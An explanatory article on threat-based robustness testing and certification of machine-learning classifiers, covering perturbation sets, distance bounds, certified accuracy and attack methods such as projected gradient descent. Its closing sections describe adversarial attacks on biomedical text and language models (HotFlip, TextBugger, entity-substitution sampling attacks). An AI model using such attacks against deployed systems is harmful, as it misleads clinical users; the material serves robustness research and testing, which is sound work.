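# Threat-based robustness certification in machine learning

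## What threat-based robustness testing means

Threat-based robustness testing checks whether a machine-learning model still gives correct answers when its inputs change. The tester picks one simple kind of change that can be described exactly in mathematics, usually any change smaller than a stated distance, and looks for inputs changed in that way on which the model fails. Robustness certification uses the same description but tries to prove that no such inputs exist. Interest in both goes back to 2013 and 2014, when two groups of researchers independently found that small, well-chosen changes to an input could cause a trained classifier to make mistakes (recounted in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

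Take a model that reads brain MRI scans and flags those with a tumour. In use it will meet scans unlike the ones it learned from, because patients move in the scanner and hospitals buy machines from different makers. A threat-based test leaves these causes aside. It allows any change at all to the pixel values, provided the changed scan x′ stays within a distance ε of the original x:

‖x′ − x‖₂ < ε

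The distance here is Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. A priority-based test starts from what commonly goes wrong in a radiology department and applies imaging artefacts and organ distortions to the scan.

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) contrast the two designs in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, a commentary on testing large medical AI models. Their examples are the MRI model and a model that reads electronic health records. For the records, the threat-based test allows any text within a given edit distance of the original, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The priority-based test misspells medical terms or replaces one with another.

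The two designs choose very different examples. Suppose a scan has 256 × 256 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and ε is 1. The threat-based test covers a scan in which one black pixel has turned almost white, and one in which every pixel has moved by 0.003 in a pattern no scanner would produce. It leaves out the image from a scanner that adds 0.05 to the brightness of every pixel, because that image is at a distance of 12.8 from the original. Text is similar. Two edits turn "hypertension" into "hypotension", the opposite condition, while it takes nine to turn "paracetamol" into "acetaminophen", which is the same drug. A limit of three edits includes the first change, which may alter the right answer, and excludes the second. The designs overlap, as Xian and colleagues acknowledge. Both can include a faint speckle of scanner noise or a one-letter typing error.

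They count most tests from two families as threat-based. Adversarial tests come from computer security and search for failures inside a distance bound, as in the examples above. Interventional tests come from the study of causality. The tester alters a cause in the process that produces the data, such as the patient's age or the image's contrast, uses a causal graph (a diagram of which variables directly affect which) to work out the consequences, and checks that the model behaves as before. Xian and colleagues object that threat-based tests often cover far more situations than are meaningful in reality, but they do not measure this. The odd pixel pattern supports their objection, though the brighter scan shows that the same test can also cover too little.

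### The terms and the condition

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model's developers worked with and the data the model receives in use. The degradation mechanism is the process that causes the shift, such as noise, typing errors, a new scanner, or a person trying to fool the model.

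A threat-based test replaces that process with a perturbation set, S(x), which contains every changed version of x that the simplified mechanism allows. For the MRI model, it is the set of all images within ε of the scan. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the set as a ball of points from which an adversary may choose, and calls this limit on the adversary the threat model. The name "threat-based" comes from that phrase.

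An attack is a guided search of S(x) for an input on which the model fails. The search is guided in that it uses what it learns about the model, such as which pixel changes lower the score of the right label, instead of trying changes at random. There need not be a real attacker. Brau and colleagues keep the word "attack" for brevity and note that the mathematics does not require intent. They also explain that guidance matters because very small harmful changes are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance.

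With y for the correct label, the model is robust at x when

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

The condition is hard to verify because it applies to every image in the ball, and even a small ball around an MRI scan holds more images than any computer could try. Brau and colleagues define robustness with a second version of the condition, which replaces y with f(x) and so requires only that the prediction not change. The two versions give different results when the model misclassifies the original input. A model that misses a tumour in the original scan and in every scan nearby satisfies the second version but fails the first. Researchers therefore count an input towards certified accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and a certificate covers it.

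A certificate is a proof, or a bound with stated confidence, that the prediction holds throughout S(x). *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 paper, used "certificate of robustness" in this sense, for a guarantee against all attacks on a given network and input. A certificate may give a yes or no at a fixed ε, or a radius within which the prediction is proven to hold. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, require any such method to answer "not verified" whenever S(x) contains a failure. A deterministic method must always do so, and one that uses random sampling must do so with at least a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

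The rule restricts only "verified" answers, so a program that answered "not verified" to every input would obey it but be useless. A "not verified" answer is therefore weak evidence that an input is not robust. As Li and colleagues explain, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is.

### Bounds from above and below

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the condition holds. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for networks of practical size, so researchers bound it from above and below.

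An attack gives an upper bound. Each time it finds a failure inside S(x), that input certainly does not count as robust, so every input the attack removes deserves removal. Those that survive may still contain failures that the search overlooked. A certificate gives a lower bound, because every correctly classified input that has one certainly counts as robust, and others without one may be robust too. Hence

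certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

provided that both figures use the same model, the same test inputs and the same perturbation set. With a sampling-based certificate the left-hand inequality holds only with the stated confidence.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the MRI model classifies 900 of 1,000 unchanged scans correctly. An attack finds failures near 200 of those 900, which leaves 700, or 70% of all the scans. A certification method then proves the model robust on 550 of those 700, or 55% of all the scans.

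```
0%                              55%      70%         90%   100%
|--------------------------------|========|-----------|-----|
          proved robust          undecided   broken    wrong
```

Robust accuracy lies somewhere on the double line, between 55% and 70%. The 15-point gap represents 150 scans for which the attack found no failure and the method found no proof of robustness. Any one of them may have a failure nearby that a better search would find, or it may be robust but require a sharper proof. A stronger attack can lower the right-hand end of the line, and a tighter method can raise the left-hand end, without any change to the model. Quoting 70% as the model's robustness assumes that the attack found a failure wherever one exists, while quoting 55% assumes that the method certified every robust scan. The whole line describes only these 1,000 scans. A claim about future patients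 must also allow for sampling error, and it holds only if those patients resemble the ones scanned here.

In experiments, the gap can be very small or very large. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The "teacher" learned from images that an attack had altered. The "student" had the same architecture and learned partly from the teacher, under a training objective that also makes proofs easier to find. The bound 2/255 means no colour value may change by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255.

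| Network and bound | Correct, unchanged images | Correct under attack | Certified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | about 42 |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |

The teachers' zeros reflect how hard these networks are to analyse. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten images for each teacher, allowed it 1,000 seconds per image, and obtained no proof for any of them. At 2/255 the student's robust accuracy must lie between 65.08% and 68.39%, whereas the teacher's could lie almost anywhere up to 72.41%, so these figures don't show which is more robust. There is some reason to think the teacher's is near the upper end, because Li and colleagues report that on models small enough for exact checking,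 such checks can confirm high robustness after strong training of the teacher's kind. But a useful figure can be proved only for the student, and making that possible meant losing 9.46 points of accuracy on ordinary images.

Robustness and certifiability are logically independent, which Brau and colleagues stress because different research communities use the words inconsistently. A network may be hard to fool even though there may be no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to the nearest point where the answer changes, but that distance may be so small that the certificate is worthless.

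The ordering of the two figures is also a check on the tools. If an attack breaks an input that has a deterministic certificate, there is a mistake somewhere. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of a published certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, but attacks within the certified distance succeeded more often than that figure allows.

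### A certificate and a regulator's approval

In medicine, "certification" has an older meaning, regulatory approval, which is easy to confuse with the mathematical one. A regulator approves a product for an intended use, based on a body of evidence in which robustness is at most one item. A mathematical certificate applies to one model, one input and one perturbation set. Neither implies the other, so a model could have certificates for every scan in its test set and still not be approved anywhere.

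Both meanings of "certification" appear in *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026). The paper mentions approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration and under Europe's CE marking as a reason to want reliable models, then develops mathematical certificates for medical image classifiers. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), the certification is a radius R such that no change to the input of Euclidean length up to R alters the output. A hospital buyer might well expect a paper with that title to explain how to get a product licensed.

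Xian and colleagues seem to have noticed the problem, since they revised the wording of their commentary. In the February 2025 preprint, they wrote that technical evaluations simplify the threat "for obtaining certification", and their abstract referred to hurdles in "testing and certification". In the article published that August, the simplified threats serve "statistical guarantees" and the hurdles are in "testing and authorization". They give no reason for the changes, but the new wording separates the mathematical matter from the regulatory one. "Statistical guarantees" is not quite right either, since a deterministic certificate is a proof about the network and involves no statistics.

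Machine learning researchers sometimes use the word loosely too. Fillioux and colleagues tried to bound how far a model's confidence can drift from its actual accuracy when someone perturbs the image. Their bound uses the slope of the confidence at the original image to estimate the steepest slope nearby, which may be greater. In their main experiments, on data similar to their calibration data, the bound held for between 90% and 99% of groups of predictions with similar confidence. This doesn't prove that the bound holds for every x′ in the set.

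### Corruption benchmarks and second datasets

The defining feature of threat-based testing is a stated set of changes that one could search or prove something about. Two common robustness checks look similar but don't state such a set.

A corruption benchmark is a fixed collection of damaged inputs. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, for example, contain photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects at set strengths. The tester runs the model once on each image and reports the accuracy, without searching for the worst case, so the result applies only to those images. Brau and colleagues note more generally that testing on a set of known cases provides no guarantee about perturbations outside it. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certifies 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction, and reports its corruption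 benchmark results separately as empirical findings. Running a benchmark amounts to a priority-based test if the damage matches what the model will meet in its intended use, as in ROOD-MRI, a benchmark of corrupted MRI scans that Xian and colleagues cite for scanner artefacts.

Measuring accuracy on a second dataset tests robustness without specifying a mechanism by which the data change. When the MRI model is tested on scans from another hospital, the patients, the scanners and the staff's labelling habits may all differ at once, by unknown amounts. If accuracy holds steady, the model may withstand each of these differences, or the second hospital may happen to be much like the first. Xian and colleagues found that accuracy on a second dataset was the most common evidence of robustness among the more than 50 biomedical models they examined, but they say it is not a rigorous guarantee because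 the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown.

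## How a distance and a bound are chosen

To define the usual kind of perturbation set, a tester chooses how to measure the change δ = x′ − x and how large that measurement may be. These two choices determine what a certificate covers.

### Measuring a change

Suppose an image has four pixels, and a change δ adds 0.3 to the first, subtracts 0.4 from the second and leaves the others alone. Then δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), and its size is different under each of the four common distances.

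| Distance | What it measures | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | the number of values that change | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | the square root of the sum of squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.4 |

For text, the counterpart is edit distance, which is 1 between "5 mg" and "50 mg".

A limit on ℓ0 lets a few pixels change completely, as a sticker would, while a limit on ℓ∞ lets every pixel change a little. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that ℓ∞ depends only on the largest change. The first change in the example could therefore grow from 0.3 to 0.39 without affecting the ℓ∞ distance.

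For an image with n values the two most common distances are related by

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If every value moves by 8/255, the ℓ2 size of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 bound for these photographs is 0.5, which excludes that change. But it allows a single value to move by half its range, almost 16 times as far as an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows. Neither bound's set of allowed changes contains the other's. A guarantee at an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 2.3/255, and a guarantee at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 covers every ℓ2 change only up to 0.031.

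### Where the customary bounds came from

Early work on deep networks set no bound on the size of a change. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They reported its size as an average per value, which is the ℓ2 distance divided by √n for an image of n values. For AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, this came to 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 steps on the 255-step scale. They assumed that changes too small to see do not normally alter what an image shows.

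Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed a limit on the ℓ∞ size of a change and looked for a harmful change within it. They based the limit on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image stores each value in steps of 1/255 and loses anything finer, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a finer difference. They also explained why such small changes could matter. If a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, moving every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. With m at 0.1 and ε at 1/255, the score rises by 1.2 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and by 59 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, though the ℓ∞ size of the change is the same.

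"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a bound ε of 0.007 in its best-known demonstration, on an ImageNet photograph. This matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the paper used a much larger bound, 0.25, for a different reason. An MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate values that vary within a range of width 0.5, and people had no difficulty reading the altered digits.

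The argument from precision supports a bound of only about 1/255, but *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used 8/255 in training on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. Practice on ImageNet had been looser still, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites tests with bounds from 2/255 to 32/255. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then fixed ℓ∞ bounds of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They took these bounds from the literature, on the understanding that the correct label should stay the same for every perturbation within the bound.

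Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no published reasons for many of the customary values. Researchers still rely heavily on precedent. *SORA* (2026), a paper on a fast training method, uses a bound of 8/255 for most of its datasets because earlier work did. The one exception is a dataset of greyscale tissue images, for which it lowers the bound to 3/255 so that the changes stay imperceptible and do not alter the correct label.

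### Attackers and their costs

If the bound is meant to describe an attacker, there ought to be attackers who work within it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, went looking for them. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit:

- Someone streaming a boxing match illegally must keep the content recognisable, but can crop or re-film it, and the viewers won't mind.
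- Someone on a list of banned faces can wear any disguise that doesn't make a guard suspicious.
- A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement, and a malware author any program that still does its job.
- A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.
- An attacker might have to start from a given input and change it so slightly that nobody could tell the two apart.

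They found no convincing real case of the last of these. Such an attacker might prefer to go unnoticed, but could nearly always use a more visible change or a different starting point instead. Yet this is the attacker that the standard ℓp rule comes closest to describing. Under that rule, which they found in well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε.

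The bound could instead be read as a limit on the attacker's cost. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), on detecting attacks, describes the equal limit on every pixel as a way to control the cost of attacking. It is hard to see what this cost would be, since moving a pixel by nine steps takes no more effort than moving it by eight. Gilmer and colleagues compare subtly altering a stop sign, which takes expertise and may not fool the car, with knocking the sign over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and always works. A distance could still track cost where each changed item adds to it, and they exempt from their criticism one earlier study of spam filters that used an ℓ0 limit and justified it realistically.

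They criticize claims about security, but accept that there may be other good reasons to study small changes. Croce and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that robustness to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient. This is reasonable as long as no change in the set alters the correct answer.

### Whether people can see the change

The bound was originally meant to keep the change unnoticeable. The usual MNIST bound of 0.3 plainly fails this test, because it lets a pixel value change by more than 76 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 may pass. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) puts the limit of visibility at 16 steps and severe alteration of the class beyond 30. These limits are based on looking at sample images and were not tested with a panel of viewers.

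However, a single number can't separate visible from invisible changes. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel, which people barely notice but which is large in any ℓp distance. If a 32 × 32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, the shift changes one column of 32 pixels, or 96 values, from one extreme to the other. Its ℓ∞ size is 1 and its ℓ2 size is √96, about 9.8, so it falls far outside both customary bounds. Raising ε enough to include the shift would also allow changes that anyone could see. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have reason to be suspicious, which no distance between two images captures.

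### Comparing results across papers

A shared bound makes it possible to compare models, whatever the bound's origin. RobustBench could compare more than 120 evaluations because the models on each leaderboard were tested with the same distance, ε and set of attacks. If each research group had picked the bound that seemed right for its own application, nobody could have said which training method worked better.

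Even so, the result of such a comparison may hold only at the chosen bound. Risse and colleagues recommend plotting a robustness curve, which gives for every ε the share of inputs that have a failure within distance ε:

R(ε) = P(there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y).

This is one minus the robust accuracy at ε, which they estimated with attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack for five small networks, calculated from their CIFAR-10 error rates.

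| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial (on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a bound of 1/255, behind two other methods at 4/255, and ahead of only ordinary training at 8/255. All three bounds are within the range that researchers commonly use on these photographs, so researchers who report only one could choose the bound that supports the conclusion they want. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one bound.

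They also prove that, for any two finite lists of bounds with no value in common, one can construct data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every bound on the first list and the other is more robust at every bound on the second. Changing the distance can also reverse which classifier is more robust. One of their networks was more robust than another at an ℓ∞ bound of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 bound of 0.1.

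Plotting certified accuracy as a curve over ε avoids the arbitrary choice of a single ε, but when two curves cross, someone still has to decide which values of ε matter.

### Separation between classes

To judge what counts as a large change, Risse and colleagues found the smallest distance between two images with different labels in each dataset. If two such images are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is D/2 from each. Once the bound ε reaches D/2, this halfway image belongs to both perturbation sets, and robustness would require a classifier to give it both labels, which is impossible. The conflict therefore begins at D/2, not at the full distance D, where Risse and colleagues place it.

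| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | Half of it, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9 |

A bound of 8/255 passes easily on CIFAR-10 but only narrowly on the traffic signs. The usual MNIST bound of 0.3, or about 76/255, would be far too large for any of the other datasets. These distances come from samples of up to 10,000 images, and a larger collection might well contain a closer pair.

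This check is useful because a bound that fails it can't be right. Passing is weaker evidence that the bound is right, because the measurement includes only images in the dataset, whereas the perturbation set includes every image within ε, and some of those may show something different from the original.

### When the right answer changes inside the set

The condition for robustness, f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x), assumes that y is the right answer for every x′. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST by looking for small changes that alter what a person sees in the image but not the model's prediction. The model is wrong on such an image because its prediction should have changed.

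Their automated method took an image of a digit, found the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the bound allowed. It produced 100 altered images for each bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on one new label.

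| ℓ∞ bound | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the labellers gave the same answer on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. It isn't surprising that a bound of 0.4 is enough, since it allows a white stroke to fade to 0.6 and a new stroke to appear at 0.4 on the black background, and people read faint strokes quite well.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested the images on a network with certificates at ε = 0.4 for 87% of the MNIST test set. On the 100 automated images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, about as expected from the certificates, but its output matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched them 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, and the network's output was constant wherever the proof applied,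 but on many of these images that output was wrong. Certified accuracy is still a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is defined using the original label throughout, but not on how often the model is right.

Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. When alterations at a bound of 0.3 changed people's answers, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against attacks at that bound never did. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained at larger bounds did worse, and that training at 0.2 already made a network more vulnerable than an undefended one.

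MNIST also shows that a bound can pass the check on separation between classes and still allow changes to the true class. Its digits are far enough apart for 0.4 to pass, yet most of the hand-made alterations at 0.4 changed the digit. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, whose digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. People can read many images without these properties, including the altered digits.

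It is less clear how far the objection extends to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because no other image dataset had models that withstood large changes. For CIFAR-10, they cite one study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers and another in which 32/255 was enough to blend one class into another. For ImageNet, they cite a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. These changes are all at least three times the customary bounds, which are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The evidence against bounds of 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST is strong, but no comparable experiment exists for the customary bounds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the assumption that labels survive changes of that size remains plausible.

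Choosing a smaller ε doesn't remove the difficulty. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that alters the true class of x. A bound above ε*(x) includes a change that the model should respond to, while a bound at or below it excludes larger changes that are harmless. On one ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. To avoid this problem, a distance would have to put every image of the same class closer to x than any image of a different class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

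### A measure that depends on direction and input

One response is to stop treating all changes of the same length alike. In 2025 Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a measure they call Projected Displacement. It rates a change by how far it moves the image towards a different class. A direction u is unsafe at x if going far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance one can go before that happens, and let ⟨δ, u⟩ be how far the change δ moves the image along u. The threat is then

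d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u).

Suppose x has only one unsafe direction, and the label changes after a distance of 2 along it. A change of length 3 in that direction has a threat of 1.5. A change of the same length has a threat of 0.75 at 60 degrees to that direction, and 0 at a right angle or in the opposite direction. The threat also depends on x, since the boundary lies in different places for different images. Any change that alters the true label has a threat above 1, so a perfect classifier would be robust at a bound of 1, and the conflict that Tramèr and colleagues describe disappears.

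The exact measure requires the true class boundaries, which the classifier is being trained to learn, so Muthukumar and colleagues approximate it. They pick 50 representative training images from each class, treat the direction from an input x to each representative of another class as unsafe, and assume that the label changes halfway to that representative. The factor of one half is an adjustable setting that no proof supports.

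The paper's main illustration is a photograph of a rose hip altered in four ways, each with the same ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The new measure gives 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for random noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that turns the picture into a different class. The one harmful change correctly scores far above the rest. But a bound of 1 would exclude the motion blur, even though the rose hip is still recognisable.

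In a larger test, they applied 150 common corruptions (30 kinds at five strengths) to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the average threats of these corruptions with those between images of different classes. Some bounds on the new measure exclude the class-changing differences and still admit most of the corruptions. No ℓ∞ bound does this, because many harmless corruptions are as large in ℓ∞ as a change of class. DreamSim, a similarity measure based on large neural networks and tuned to human judgements, separated corruptions from class changes about as well, but the new measure needs only labelled training data.

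They also retested robust ImageNet models on changes that satisfied an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255 and a limit on the new measure. The best model's accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32%. Another model's rose from 4% to 17%, and it moved from last place among the six to fifth. Some rise was to be expected, since the second limit can only remove changes from the set. The attack was probably also weak, because it searched under the ℓ∞ bound alone and then pulled the result back inside the second limit. It may have missed failures that a search designed for the smaller set would find. Muthukumar and colleagues invite others to develop better-adapted attacks.

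The approximation can also assign a higher threat to a change in the background than to a change in the main object. In one example, a change confined to the background received a threat of 1.4, while one confined to the object received 0.68. A version of the measure that ignores everything outside the object changed these values to 0 and 1.78, but it requires an outline of the object in every image. Even the basic measure requires the correct label of x to determine which directions are unsafe, so it can be computed for images in a labeled test set but not for a new patient's scan at a hospital, where the label isn't yet known.

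## Searching inside the bound for failures

Once the distance and the bound are settled, an attack looks for the most damaging change they allow. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, write the search as a maximization:

δ* = argmax L(y, f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ) denotes the model's scores, and the loss L rises as those scores favor the correct label y less. The search uses the loss because the predicted label is only right or wrong, so while it is still right, it doesn't indicate which changes to the input would bring the model closer to an error.

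### A linear example

Take a model with three inputs and weights w = (2, −1, 0.5). It computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and answers "tumour" if the score is above zero. A patient with a tumour has the inputs x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), which give a score of 0.9, so the model is right. Let ε be 0.3.

A change δ alters the score by w·δ = 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each input can move by up to 0.3 regardless of the others, so the worst change moves every input by 0.3 against the sign of its weight. The score falls by 0.3 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.05, to −0.15, and the model misses the tumour.

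An ℓ2 limit applies to all the inputs jointly, and the worst change, δ = −0.3w/‖w‖₂, alters each input in proportion to its weight. The score falls by 0.3 × √5.25, or about 0.69, and stays positive. No other change of that length lowers the score more, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of w·δ to ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂. Under an ℓ1 limit, the worst change alters only the input with the largest weight, by the full amount allowed.

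| Limit on δ | Worst change | Fall in score | New score | Bound at which the score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 1.05 | −0.15 | 0.26 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.262, 0.131, −0.065) | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.3, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

All three rows follow one rule. If the limit is ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, the largest possible fall is

ε × ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

‖w‖_q is called the dual norm. An ℓ∞ limit pairs with the ℓ1 norm of the weights, an ℓ1 limit with their ℓ∞ norm, and an ℓ2 limit with their ℓ2 norm. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, shows that no change within the limit can lower the score by more than this, and the changes in the table achieve this maximum. For a linear model, the same calculation therefore finds the worst change and proves that no other is worse. Dividing the original score by the dual norm gives the last column.

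Random changes do far less damage. If each input moves by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, the answer flips about once in 384 tries. The difference grows with the number of inputs, n. If the weights are equal in size, the worst ℓ∞ change shifts the output in proportion to n, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, while moving each input up or down by ε at random typically shifts it only in proportion to √n. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3072 inputs, so the worst change shifts the output √3072, or about 55, times as far as a typical random one. Even if half the worst change were enough to flip the answer, a random change would have to shift the output by almost 28 standard deviations to flip it.

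### Projected gradient descent

A neural network behaves almost linearly over a small enough step, with the gradient of the loss taking the place of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* took a single step of size ε using only the signs of the gradient, which is the ℓ∞ solution above. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), a paper on extracting information from biomedical text, presents this alongside a version that divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length, which is the ℓ2 solution.

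One large step often misses, since the slope may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slope again at each. For an image it works as follows:

1. Start at the original image x or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image.
3. Move a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Under an ℓ∞ limit, add α × sign(g); under an ℓ2 limit, add α × g/‖g‖₂.
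4. If the new image lies outside the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest one inside. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means cutting every value back to within ε of its original. Keep brightness between 0 and 1 as well.
5. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise return to step 2 until the steps run out, then perhaps begin again from another random point.

On the linear model with α = 0.1, the score goes from 0.9 to 0.55, 0.20 and −0.15. A fourth step would reach (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), and the projection would bring it back to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5).

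Adversarial training is built on the same search. *RanAT4BIE* credits *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* with combining the search and the training in a min-max problem, in which an inner search finds the change that raises the loss most and an outer one adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the changed input. Mouton and colleagues used 10 steps of PGD for each training image, and 100 to make altered images for a separate experiment.

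### Searching through text

Step 3 has no direct counterpart for text, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "aspirin" to "ibuprofen". A search that has to return readable text must choose among discrete edits. If each word in a 20-word sentence has 50 possible substitutes, there are about 476,000 ways to replace at most two words, and allowing a third replacement adds over 142 million.

Guided methods reduce this search by choosing where to edit the text. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021) applied four of them to biomedical text, including HotFlip and TextBugger. HotFlip flips characters and needs access to the model's internals. TextBugger injects misspellings and can run with or without that access. The paper also describes scoring each word by its importance to the prediction and using word vectors trained on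 biomedical articles.

Before writing the 2025 commentary on specifications, Xian's group tried a different kind of search. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of drugs, diseases and other biomedical entities with others of the same type. The language models they attacked are now outdated, but the design is still useful. In a multiple-choice question, the search replaces a wrong option with another name and leaves the right option unchanged, so a model that has learned the answer should still pick it.

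The search picks each new name at random, with a probability that depends on its distance from the old one in a space where similar names lie close together. If the probability were proportional to the square of the distance, candidates at distances 1, 2 and 4 would have chances of 5%, 19% and 76%. The search needs no gradients, and Xian, Lee and colleagues report that it used queries more efficiently than a black-box search guided by estimated gradients. They also report that the harmful names fell into two groups with distinct characteristics. The substitutions could also distort Shapley values, which explain an answer by dividing the credit for it among the words.

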